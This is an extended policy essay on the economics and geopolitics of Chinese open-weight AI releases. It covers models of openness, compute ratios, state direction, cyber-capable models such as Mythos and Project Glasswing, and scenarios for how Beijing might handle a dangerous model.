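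Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports from January 2026 that Alibaba's technical team wanted to release weights in full while management gave higher priority to API revenue. They suggest that this disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then the cloud division's chief technology officer, but that is doubtful. Caixin Global (2026) credits Zhou with defining the open-source strategy, and Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* describes a newly hired researcher as still reporting to him in March.

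Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, left in March. Caixin Global reports disagreements over how to organize the laboratory and mentions the company's growing emphasis on products. Yicai Global's source blames rivalry between internal teams. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told staff on March 5 that the company would keep its open-source strategy, but CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026) describes the company as trying to measure how open release affected API sales. The tension over revenue was evidently real, but there is much less evidence that it drove anyone out.

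### What economic models of openness predict

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, considers a profit-seeking company deciding when to publish a new model. The company can publish immediately, so that outsiders improve the model and its own applications benefit sooner, or keep the model closed for one more period and sell access. The further the model is ahead of the best open alternative, the more the company gains by keeping it closed. In data on 86 models, a lead of 10 points on MMLU, a widely used test scored out of 100, was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release.

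Habibi measures a company's lead against the best open model. A Chinese company can trail OpenAI and still be ahead of every other open developer, which gives it a reason to stop releasing its models openly. Alibaba's closed Max models fit this prediction.

Habibi's result on company size fits China less well. He finds that companies with a moderate share of the applications that could use a model are the most likely to publish it. A company that owns nearly all of the applications needs no outside help, and a small company with few applications does better by selling access immediately. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek have few applications of their own, yet they publish their models. This is probably because the small company in Habibi's analysis can find buyers for a closed model, while Zhipu could not find them in the United States.

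Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, provide a way to include that difficulty. Their game has a developer with a general model of performance *α₀* and a specialist who can improve it to *α₁*. The two bargain over how to split the revenue, which equals *α₁*. The developer then chooses an openness *ω* between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. Without regulation, the developer's payoff is

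*U* = [*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*)]*α₁* − *α₀ω* − *cα₁*(1 − *ω*).

Here *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, *ε* is its gain in reputation from an open one, and *c* is the cost of running the model, which users take over as openness rises. The term *α₀ω* is the cost of documenting and releasing the model safely. The specialist's best response is

*α₁* = *α₀* + *ω*[1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*]/2.

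Outsiders improve a weak model by as much as a strong one (*α₁* − *α₀* does not depend on *α₀*), but the revenue the developer gives up by publishing grows with the model's performance. Qiu and colleagues therefore find that developers generally close their models as performance improves, and open them at least partly when performance is low and specialists' work matters most.

This example uses invented values to show what happens when customers refuse a company's hosted service. It compares only the two extremes, a closed model and a fully open one. With *c* = 0.1 and *ε* = 0.5, a company earns (*δ* − 0.1)*α₀* from the closed model and 0.225 − 0.5*α₀* from the open one. A company that customers trust keeps 80% of closed revenue (*δ* = 0.8), and one they distrust keeps 10% (*δ* = 0.1).

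| Starting performance *α₀* | Closed, trusted company | Closed, distrusted company | Fully open, either company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.025 |

At a performance of 0.3, the trusted company closes its model and the distrusted one opens its model, although the two are equally good. This is roughly Li's account of Zhipu. In the bottom row neither company opens its model, but only because better models cost more to release in the game. In practice, uploading a stronger model does not obviously cost more. Without that added cost, the distrusted company would open its model at every performance level, while the trusted one would still close its model once performance passed about 1.1.

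Qiu and colleagues model a game with only one developer. They leave to future work the situation Chinese companies are in, where several challengers compete with a closed incumbent.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes competition over two periods. In the first, an incumbent chooses its fee and how open to make its model, and a business adapts that model for its users. In the second, a competitor offers another model. Published tools and information make the incumbent's model easier to adapt, but they also make it easier for the business to switch to the competitor. Experience with the incumbent's model makes the business less likely to switch.

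When that experience counts for little, the incumbent opens fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. When it counts for more, the incumbent restricts openness to keep the customer. When it counts for a great deal, the incumbent lowers its fee and opens up again, though not completely. Sharma observes that customers can leave Chinese models within months, which suggests the first case. But that case also requires a high fee, and a developer whose weights anyone can host has trouble charging one. Moonshot is trying to solve that problem by demanding a share of hosts' revenue.

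### Whether Beijing has a strategy

In *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026), Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk sees no coordinated plan to undercut Western laboratories. He argues that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which he considers China's leading laboratories, own no complement, such as Nvidia's chips, that would gain from cheap models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) also treats owning complements as more important to investors than a model's ranking. If the three companies cannot profit from driving prices down, a plan that relied on them would need someone to cover their losses.

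Schneider thinks such a plan may be emerging. He cites Xi Jinping's July speech in Shanghai and the recent investment in DeepSeek. He also notes that paying laboratories to drive down the price of AI would cost Beijing far less than it has spent on cars, solar panels and semiconductors. For now, he attributes the releases partly to the founders' sincere belief in open source, a motive that none of the economic models above includes.

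Cheung and Wang, however, call Beijing's support a "calculated strategy", though they accept that companies have their own reasons. The best argument for their side is that the government could have stopped the releases. Because it did not, Webster infers that officials did not consider the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That inference is sound only if someone in government examined the models first. ChinaTalk reports that the government did not seem to check releases for cyber or biological capabilities, and that K3 apparently came out without close scrutiny. Beijing may therefore have permitted some releases without considering their risks.

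Official language is weaker evidence that the state drives open release than it looks. Xi's call to "encourage open source and openness" repeats a phrase that Webster traces to a 2017 national AI plan. Large language models did not exist then, so the plan's drafters cannot have had model weights in mind. Still, a company choosing a release policy in 2025 could reasonably expect openness to please officials.

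The state also funds the sector. State entities have invested in Zhipu, and some local governments support projects that work with open-source communities. But Meinhardt and colleagues report that most public support creates favorable conditions, such as by providing computing infrastructure and training engineers, rather than directly subsidizing open-weight developers. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before its success. Public money also doesn't automatically produce openness. In Xu and colleagues' model, a small subsidy for using AI leads the incumbent to open up under some conditions, and to raise its fee and restrict access under others.

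If companies drive open releases, the large number of Chinese releases is weak evidence about whether China benefits from them. Zhipu considers its own revenue and reputation when it decides to publish a model, but it doesn't bear the harm when someone uses that model to break into a hospital's network.

### Telling tolerance from direction

A government directs open release, rather than just tolerating it, if it gets companies to publish models when doing so doesn't suit them. ByteDance had one of the largest hosted-access businesses to lose, so a government set on openness would have had to press it hard, but the company kept Doubao closed. Former Alibaba staff cited in KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* said China's large technology companies were debating in 2023 whether to open their models at all. The companies made different choices under the same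 government.

State funding would be better evidence that the government directs open release if it came with conditions. A state investor could require a laboratory to publish its weights, or a ministry could make up the hosted revenue that a laboratory lost by publishing. An investment without such terms shows only that the state wants the company to succeed. The evidence of actual instructions so far points toward restriction. The Commerce Ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, reported in July 2026, concerned limits on the most advanced models, and Announcement 48 later proposed export controls. Both concern the power to stop a release, and a government can have that power without ever ordering a release.

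No published order tells companies to release models, but regulators could still be pressing for releases informally, since developers are in regular informal contact with them, according to ChinaTalk. Founders who believe in open source would publish without being told to, so their releases don't show whether the government played a role. The most useful evidence would come from a company whose managers wanted to close a model and could not. Alibaba is the closest case, but its managers reportedly favored API revenue in January 2026, and it later withheld its best Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 models.

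## The case that open release favors whoever has the most compute

A company that publishes its weights gives Microsoft the same files as it gives a startup in Shenzhen, and Microsoft has many more chips to run them on. Free models may win customers and goodwill for a state with less compute but still give the most help to the rival it is trying to catch. This objection applies to training, where falling costs help the leader as well as its followers, and to inference, where whoever has more chips can do more with the same weights.

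### Access and performance effects

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, ask who benefits from such savings. In their model, spending *i* buys *h*(*i*) operations, and training turns those operations into performance *p*:

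*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

Cheaper chips raise *h*, and better algorithms raise *a*. Each change has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys higher performance for every developer, including the richest.

In Heim and Pilz's example, as costs fall, a large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by a medium-sized company and then an individual. By the time the company has it, the large investor may have moved on to a stronger one. Their summary, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, calls the interval before others catch up a "critical period". The leader can use it to prepare defenses, but the capability will spread eventually even if the leader shares nothing.

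A rough calculation shows how followers can improve without closing the gap. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips double in operations per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates double what a dollar of training buys every six and a half months. A country with one-twentieth of the leader's budget would need just over four doublings, or about 28 months, to reach the leader's present performance. But the leader would get the same doublings over that time, so its lead would still be 28 months.

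Estimates of China's actual lag are shorter, from six months to two years. Distillation explains some of the difference. Another reason, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with far fewer chips can concentrate them on a few important runs.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that each actor's spending stays constant and that everyone gets the same improvements. Dropping those assumptions mostly favors the leader. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023, and leading companies have stopped publishing many of their methods. But followers benefit when performance reaches a ceiling. For example, software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer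 developer can no longer buy a useful advantage there.

They also begin by assuming that actors can use only models they have trained themselves, which is no longer true once models are openly released. Their example of a release is Llama 2, which Meta, a large developer, shared with smaller ones. When a follower publishes a model that is behind the frontier, weaker actors save the cost of training their own. The leader already has a better model, so it gains mainly from the published methods.

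Those methods may help the leader more than anyone else. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate advances that help at every scale from those that help mainly in large training runs. They measure each advance by how many times more training compute the older method would need to match it. For the mixture of experts, which DeepSeek used in V3, they estimate a factor of about seven and conclude that most of the benefit comes at large scale.

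Their experiments are less conclusive. On two sizes of small model, the advances that help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. The advances that need scale hurt the smaller model and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. The direction of these results fits their claim, but both models were far smaller than the size at which the large gains should appear.

### The same weights on more chips

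A country's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run. Pilz and colleagues write that even when models approach a performance ceiling, a large compute investor may be able to defend itself by running more copies, or faster ones.

RAND's central argument is that open release favors the country with the most compute. It compares AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times its rival's compute can run ten times as many of them in drug research, logistics or AI research, even if the rival's systems are just as good. RAND's figures for the American compute advantage range from about six to one to ten to one, but the reasoning holds at either ratio.

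Some invented numbers show what this means for open release. Suppose a state's effective capability is the quality of the best model it can use, multiplied by its compute. State A has 100 units of compute and a model of quality 1.0. State B has 5 units, Liang's figure for China taken at face value, and a model of quality 0.8. All other countries together have 20 units and a model of quality 0.5. The table also covers the case where B's model is better than A's, with a quality of 1.1.

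| Case (illustration) | A | B | Others | A's share | B's share | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps a weaker model (0.8) | 100 | 4 | 10 | 87.7% | 3.5% | 25 to 1 |
| B releases the weaker model | 100 | 4 | 16 | 83.3% | 3.3% | 25 to 1 |
| B keeps a better model (1.1) | 100 | 5.5 | 10 | 86.6% | 4.8% | 18.2 to 1 |
| B releases the better model | 110 | 5.5 | 22 | 80.0% | 4.0% | 20 to 1 |

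A has no use for the weaker model. Releasing it raises the other countries from 10 to 16, which reduces A's share of the total from 87.7% to 83.3%. B's own share also falls, from 3.5% to 3.3%, because the total grows while B does not. A is still 25 times as capable as B. A government that mainly wanted to dilute A's dominance would have reason to release the model, and it would give up very little.

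B has less incentive to release its model once that model is better than A's but B still has less compute. If B keeps the model to itself, A has 18.2 times B's capability. Release raises A's capability from 100 to 110 units, or 20 times B's. In total, it adds 22 units of capability worldwide, of which A gets 10 and B gets none.

More generally, if B always releases its best model, A's lead cannot fall below the ratio of their compute, because A can switch to B's model whenever it is better. B can reduce A's lead below 20 to one only if it has a better model and does not release it.

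Twenty to one probably overstates the real ratio. If B had 14 units, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the compute acquired since 2022, A's lead over B's weaker model would be about nine to one. The better model is also hypothetical for now. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Epoch AI's index of general capability has consistently shown Chinese models behind.

### Diminishing returns to compute

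Multiplying quality by compute assumes that twice as many chips do twice as much useful work. If capability rises only with the square root of compute, A has 10 and B, with its weaker model, has about 1.8, so A's lead shrinks from 25 to one to about 5.6 to one. If B has the better model instead, releasing it still widens A's lead by a tenth, from about 4.1 to one to about 4.5 to one. Diminishing returns reduce A's advantage, but B still doesn't gain from release.

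Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that returns on a single difficult task diminish. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of a model's token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to its success rate. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task, a 20-fold difference like the one between A and B. On the smaller budget, one recent model had an 80% success rate on cyber tasks that take a human around 40 minutes. On the larger budget, it had the same success rate on tasks that take a human around four hours.

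That is a sixfold increase. AISI's estimate for the current frontier rises about sevenfold, from roughly two hours to 14. The increase would be 20-fold if it were proportional to compute and 4.5-fold if it were proportional to the square root of compute, so the measured gain is closer to the square root. Extra compute helps most in subjects where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On a healthcare test, every model's performance leveled off within its usual budget.

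But a state with less compute can still give some tasks a large budget. A run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average, so B can afford full-length attempts at the tasks it cares about most, though not as many as A can. If A uses its extra chips to work on more tasks instead of spending longer on each, its advantage stays close to proportional to its compute until it runs out of tasks worth doing. Checking all the software that a country's hospitals, banks and power stations use would involve a very large number of tasks.

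The formula also oversimplifies by treating many weak copies as a substitute for a strong one. AISI found that older models gained less from larger budgets than newer ones did, and some tasks may be beyond a weak model however long it runs. If a model of quality 0.8 can do a task that a model of quality 0.5 cannot, releasing the stronger model gives other countries an ability they lacked. That is the kind of change that matters most for dual-use capabilities, and a rise from 10 to 16 greatly understates it.

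### American use of Chinese models

In the example, A ignores any model that is worse than its own, but American companies use such models. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes programming software, used Kimi to help build its coding agent Composer 2. DoorDash, a delivery company, gives "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, and the AI developer Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes companies as already moving from premium models to cheaper Chinese ones before K3 appeared.

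These companies had stronger American models available but used Kimi for jobs it could do well enough, and presumably more cheaply. So A gains something even from a model of quality 0.8, and releasing that model hurts B's relative position more than the example suggests.

Quality also varies from task to task. Zhipu reported that its open GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 78.0%. Noahpinion, a newsletter on economics, notes that nobody had independently verified the results. The 0.7-point difference on CyberGym means little, but if a Chinese model had a large lead in finding flaws, Americans could use it for that and their own models for other tasks. A would then gain from B's release even if A's best model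 remained stronger overall.

Washington could prevent some of this use. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that the White House was considering putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Americans would then need a license for access. More than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter opposing restrictions. Microsoft and Nvidia sell products that complement AI models, so they can profit from a Chinese release that takes sales from OpenAI or Anthropic. A ban would deprive American businesses of cheap models, but it would not stop American intelligence agencies from studying the published weights.

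### Other countries' compute

The example treats the rest of the world as neutral. B's position looks much better if some of the other countries side with it and their capability counts as B's. Releasing the weaker model increases the share held by B and its partners as long as the partners have more than about 4% of the other countries' compute. For the better model, the threshold is about 10%, because A takes so much of the gain. Both thresholds are low, so the case against release depends heavily on who counts as a partner.

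Using a Chinese model does not by itself make a country China's partner. A hospital in Brazil that runs K3 has better software, but Beijing cannot use the hospital's computers in a dispute with Washington. Partnership in the relevant sense would mean sharing research, defending each other's networks or lending computing power. The 29 founding members of the organization in Shanghai have not obviously promised any of these.

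Many countries also have little compute of their own, and few of their users could run a model as large as K3 on their own hardware. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of software for running models locally, cites earlier work arguing that even the most open model does not allow meaningful participation in AI while a few firms hold most of the compute for training and inference. Other countries may therefore get much of their benefit from a Chinese model by running it on chips rented from American companies.

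Foreign hosting only partly benefits B. When a customer uses K3 on Microsoft's cloud, the customer gets the model's output, Microsoft collects the fee, and Moonshot gets whatever share it has negotiated. Collecting that share is awkward because the companies that owe the money would also be counting the tokens, as The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* points out. Moonshot does get publicity, because its license requires any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.

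B may benefit more from the chips that foreign hosting frees. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that Chinese laboratories can use more of their scarce compute for training because China began adopting AI later than the United States did. That advantage will shrink as Chinese demand grows, but foreign hosts can slow this by serving customers who would otherwise need Chinese chips. The example leaves out training, since it uses all of B's compute to run models. If release lets B train a better model next year, B can decide then whether to publish it.

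### Compute ratios and the capability gap

Since K3, some writers have argued that the ratio of compute matters more than the gap between the best models. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk discussion from July 2026, Jordan Schneider imagines that free Chinese models leave little profit in developing models anywhere. Development would probably slow, but he estimates that there would still be ten times as much compute outside China as inside it, and so ten times as many AI agents doing useful work. Their users would also stop paying what he calls a tax, the share of the price, perhaps one-third, that funds research. If he is right, a successful Chinese price war would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic but could help the wider American economy.

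AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* defends a forecasting scenario with the claim that the contest "all comes down to compute". In the scenario, China steals American algorithms and even model weights, yet trails by three to six months through 2028. A scenario is not evidence, but the same reasoning applies to open release, because a country that copies a model does not acquire the data centers along with it. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that the supply of advanced chips and memory is still what limits its compute.

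Aqib Zakaria, also of ChinaTalk, objects that nobody may be left to pay for better models. If customers stop caring about the difference between the best American model and a free Chinese one, developers on both sides will earn too little and need what he calls life support. Schneider replies only that they will figure it out. The objection is serious, because A's lead in quality depends on that money. In the example, though, the worst outcome is that A loses its quality advantage, falls back on B's free model and leads by 20 to one instead of 25 to one. That change understates A's loss in security, because A would no longer have a critical period in which to prepare for a dangerous capability before others had it.

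Schneider's argument allows for Chinese and American models to be equally good, so K3's quality doesn't refute it. He has in mind shortages like the one that made Moonshot stop taking new subscribers. K3 did seem to some observers to refute the emphasis on compute. A week before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, then produced a model that early assessments put level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence against the view that a chip shortage would keep Chinese models far behind.

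Falling prices raise a different doubt about this case. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Much of what is expensive to run now could soon be cheap for a state with few chips. As in training, the country with more compute benefits too, so the ratio between how much the two can run stays the same. That ratio matters where there is always more to do, as in scientific research or the search for software flaws. It doesn't matter for a task of limited size, such as processing tax returns, once a state can run enough copies of a model to finish it.

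The best reply to Schneider is that American compute may not benefit America. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, a commentary with Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen, Bresnick (2026) points out that American-owned data centers rent capacity to companies that serve Chinese models around the world. At least 16 such companies headquartered outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than half of the cloud market, and the Trump administration wants to export more American-designed chips. Each data center built with those chips is another place where a Chinese model can run. A's compute can therefore help B win if the contest is over whose models the world's businesses build on.

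That reply is more persuasive about customers and influence than about security. A Brazilian company that uses DeepSeek on an American server adds to DeepSeek's reputation, and perhaps to its income, but it gives the Chinese government no chips to use in a conflict. The US government could also order American hosts to stop serving the model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting a lag in compute and models for about ten years while it builds up chip production and relies on its strength in applications. Open release suits this strategy while Chinese models are behind, because it wins users and gives the leader little. If a Chinese model took the lead before Chinese chip production had caught up, publishing it would give the better model to the United States, which would have far more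 chips to run it on.

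## The case for controlling dangerous capability despite a compute shortage

A Chinese model is dangerous to publish if it can break into systems that matter to Beijing, even if some American models are better. Many of those systems are in China. A state with few chips could publish its general models, get most of the benefits of openness, and still withhold the few models that are best at hacking.

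### What the releasing state gives up

A *zero-day* is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Intruders value zero-days because nobody has a fix. A model that finds them gives its owner a steady supply, but publishing the weights shrinks that supply by letting targets check their own code with the same model. In ChinaTalk's July 2026 article on how Beijing might respond to such a model, Jordan Schneider doubts that Xi Jinping would accept this loss in return for good publicity. He mentions Xi's liking for the "assassin's mace", a Chinese term for a weapon with which a weaker power can surprise a stronger one.

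The tool may be less useful than Schneider assumes. Lily Ottinger, a staff writer at ChinaTalk, says that China has long collected zero-days systematically and often decides that the risks of using them outweigh the benefits, since it has trade and diplomatic relations to protect. A larger stock would not remove that reason for restraint. American agencies also presumably have access to models at least as strong, so China would have an advantage only over countries with nothing comparable. In one of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios, Beijing uses a secret model against Paraguay's citizen records and European semiconductor suppliers, and avoids American targets because they are better defended.

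Such an advantage might also be brief. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would match its restricted Claude Mythos Preview model within 6 to 12 months.

### Who else receives the model

The Chinese government's opponents could download an open model too. Schneider imagines an official report that a separatist group abroad has used a Chinese model to steal and leak party documents. He notes that China has never had a disclosure on the scale of WikiLeaks. In 2012, he adds, the New York Times' reporting on wealth connected to elite politicians was enough to change how officials thought about access to foreign news.

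A more ordinary worry is that criminals will use open models. Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk writer, mentions the scammers in Myanmar who want Chinese citizens' personal data. In September 2025, two bodies under China's internet regulator issued the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework proposes better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others, but they find this remedy unsatisfying.

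Many Chinese networks are poorly defended. Aqib Zakaria expects state-owned enterprises, whose security he calls notoriously poor, to be among the first victims of a strong open model. Nearly 100 people from Chinese regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar on June 16, 2026 about the risks that Mythos posed to finance, according to the research firm Trivium China. Attacks abroad could also hurt Beijing. Ottinger thinks the worst embarrassment would be someone using a Chinese model to shut down a Chinese-built nuclear reactor in a partner country.

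Schneider argues that control might win inside the government because the gains from release are spread thinly while the harms are concentrated. Chipmakers, cloud companies and diplomats each gain something when a model spreads. If someone uses it to attack a ministry, the security services must deal with the damage and probably take the blame. This is a good reason to expect restrictions, but it doesn't show that they would benefit China, which could gain overall from a release that its security services oppose.

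The better argument for caution is that a state can still publish a harmless model after withholding it, but cannot recall a dangerous one after release. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a three-month delay costs a developer $50 million, and that there is a 5% chance that tests during the delay would reveal an ability whose release would cost the country more than $1 billion. The expected loss avoided is then more than $50 million, so the delay is worthwhile for the country, though the developer may disagree because it pays for the delay.

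That calculation assumes that the tests work. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that without reliable measures of dangerous capability, regulators will misjudge some models, and any dangerous open model they wrongly clear will spread worldwide. A chip shortage makes this problem worse. Ottinger got the impression from talking to Chinese researchers that they make their models only as safe as the law requires, because they have little compute to spare.

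### Project Glasswing

The best-known attempt to give defenders a dangerous model first is American. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not plan to make the model generally available. It promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

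Anthropic withheld the model because it had no safeguards strong enough to stop misuse. It also expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. One flaw it reported had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, but fixing them was harder than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 gives separate figures for the company's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

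| Stage of the open-source scan, by May 22, 2026 | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people so far | 1,752 |
| Confirmed by them as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a fix. Anthropic says that maintainers were still early in the customary 90-day repair period and that its count probably missed some fixes. It also admits that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and that some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked it to slow down. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds something "fishy" in the data and criticizes the company for withholding details. He also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about that, restricting Mythos protected less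 than Anthropic supposed.

Anthropic then widened access in stages. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The same month it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passes risky requests to a weaker model. On October 6 it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who pass its checks.

Some Chinese commentators saw selling scarce access to such a model as a business plan. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, compared it to collecting protection money. Founder Park also argued that laboratories with weaker models cannot distill a model if its owner won't sell them access, which would hurt Chinese developers in particular.

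### Hardening the rival first

Glasswing also changes what China would risk by publishing a similar model. None of the named launch partners is Chinese, and Anthropic does not officially offer Claude in China. American companies may therefore have months to fix their software before an equally capable Chinese model appears. If the Chinese developer published the weights immediately, attackers everywhere would gain a tool that works better against Chinese networks than against American ones. ChinaTalk's scenarios include this possibility.

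The size of the effect depends on how much software the two countries share. Suppose each country's software has 1,000 serious flaws, 600 in programs that both countries use and 400 in programs that only it uses. Before a new model is released, American defenders use it to fix half the flaws in both groups. China installs the fixes to shared programs just as quickly, but nobody has scanned the programs that only China uses. On the day of release, attackers can exploit 500 flaws in the United States and 700 in China. If Chinese defenders had also used the model privately and fixed half of their 400 domestic flaws before the release, both countries would have 500.

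These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how Glasswing protects China too wherever both countries use the same program. When Anthropic reports a flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, a Chinese bank can install the same repair as an American one. China is at a disadvantage only where it uses software that the Glasswing partners don't check, or where its organizations are slower to install updates. The low repair rate in May also means that the American head start was smaller than the number of flaws found suggests, at least in open-source software.

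This argument supports a delay, not permanent secrecy. Once Chinese organizations have repaired their systems, the model is less useful against them, and the state can reconsider publishing it. To use a zero-day in a shared program against foreigners, however, a state must leave it unrepaired, which also exposes its own hospitals and banks. In ChinaTalk's version of a staged Chinese release, ministries and the State Grid search their own systems for flaws while the Ministry of State Security looks for ones to use abroad, and these activities conflict for any program that both countries use.

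It is also unclear when the delay could end. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a guest on a July ChinaTalk podcast, says cybersecurity specialists he knows increasingly expect a period of chaos followed by much more secure software, though he calls the question unsettled. If they are right, China could wait out the chaos and then publish the model. Schneider asks what happens if people keep finding new dangers in the model after two months of private use. Officials might extend the delay to six months, and then find it hard to argue for release at all.

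### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

Tang Jie of Zhipu predicted in June 2026 that China would have a model that matched Mythos by the end of the year. The American think tank IAPS put the date at February 2027. ChinaTalk described three ways Beijing might handle a hypothetical Zhipu model called GLM 6.

In the "let it rip" scenario, Zhipu publishes the weights within hours of announcing the model. Security researchers find out what it can do only afterward. Beijing decides it can tolerate the damage, but checks later models for cyber capabilities before release.

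In the "Chinese Glasswing" scenario, Zhipu warns the internet regulator. Ministries and important state companies get the model first. Officials keep evaluating it because nobody wants to be responsible for what follows a release. Large technology companies and provincial governments get access two months later, and other Chinese businesses some months after that. Foreigners eventually get hosted access and a weakened open version.

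In the "black box" scenario, the government keeps the full model for its own use, including in defense. Zhipu gets a profitable contract and may publish only a version with reduced hacking ability.

The four writers then estimated how likely each scenario was. The last column adds the two scenarios in which the state restricts the model.

| Writer | Let it rip | Chinese Glasswing | Black box | Either restriction |
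|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% | 80% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% | 55% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% | 65% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% | 70% |

These are informed opinions, not data. The four are colleagues who discussed the question, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent experts. They also wrote before Announcement 48. Still, all four thought some form of restriction was more likely than not, even though Kimi K3 had just been released without visible intervention and Xi had just praised openness in Shanghai.

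Their main disagreement is over whether the government would recognize a dangerous model in time. Zakaria gives "let it rip" a high probability because regulators apparently have no cyber tests of their own, so they would have to hear of the danger from the developer and believe it. Ottinger adds that everyone with enough expertise to brief the government also has an interest in the outcome. But Sheehan points to the internet regulator's informal contact with companies, which at one time included weekly meetings with their policy staff. He thinks it would be self-destructive for a company to publish such a model without warning.

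Zhang bases her high figure for the "black box" on China's history of developing its nuclear weapons and first satellite in secret. Some of the researchers could not speak about their work for decades. She thinks a model would be easier to hide than a factory, because outsiders cannot tell from satellite images which chips a data center holds or how busy they are. China also has several strong laboratories, so the state could take one company's best model and leave the others to compete abroad. Schneider replies that the government's crackdown on technology companies taught Xi that the state cannot produce such breakthroughs by itself. Zhang accepts that secret programs would be hard to staff, because China has few top AI researchers and Beijing would probably hesitate to admit the many who have spent time overseas.

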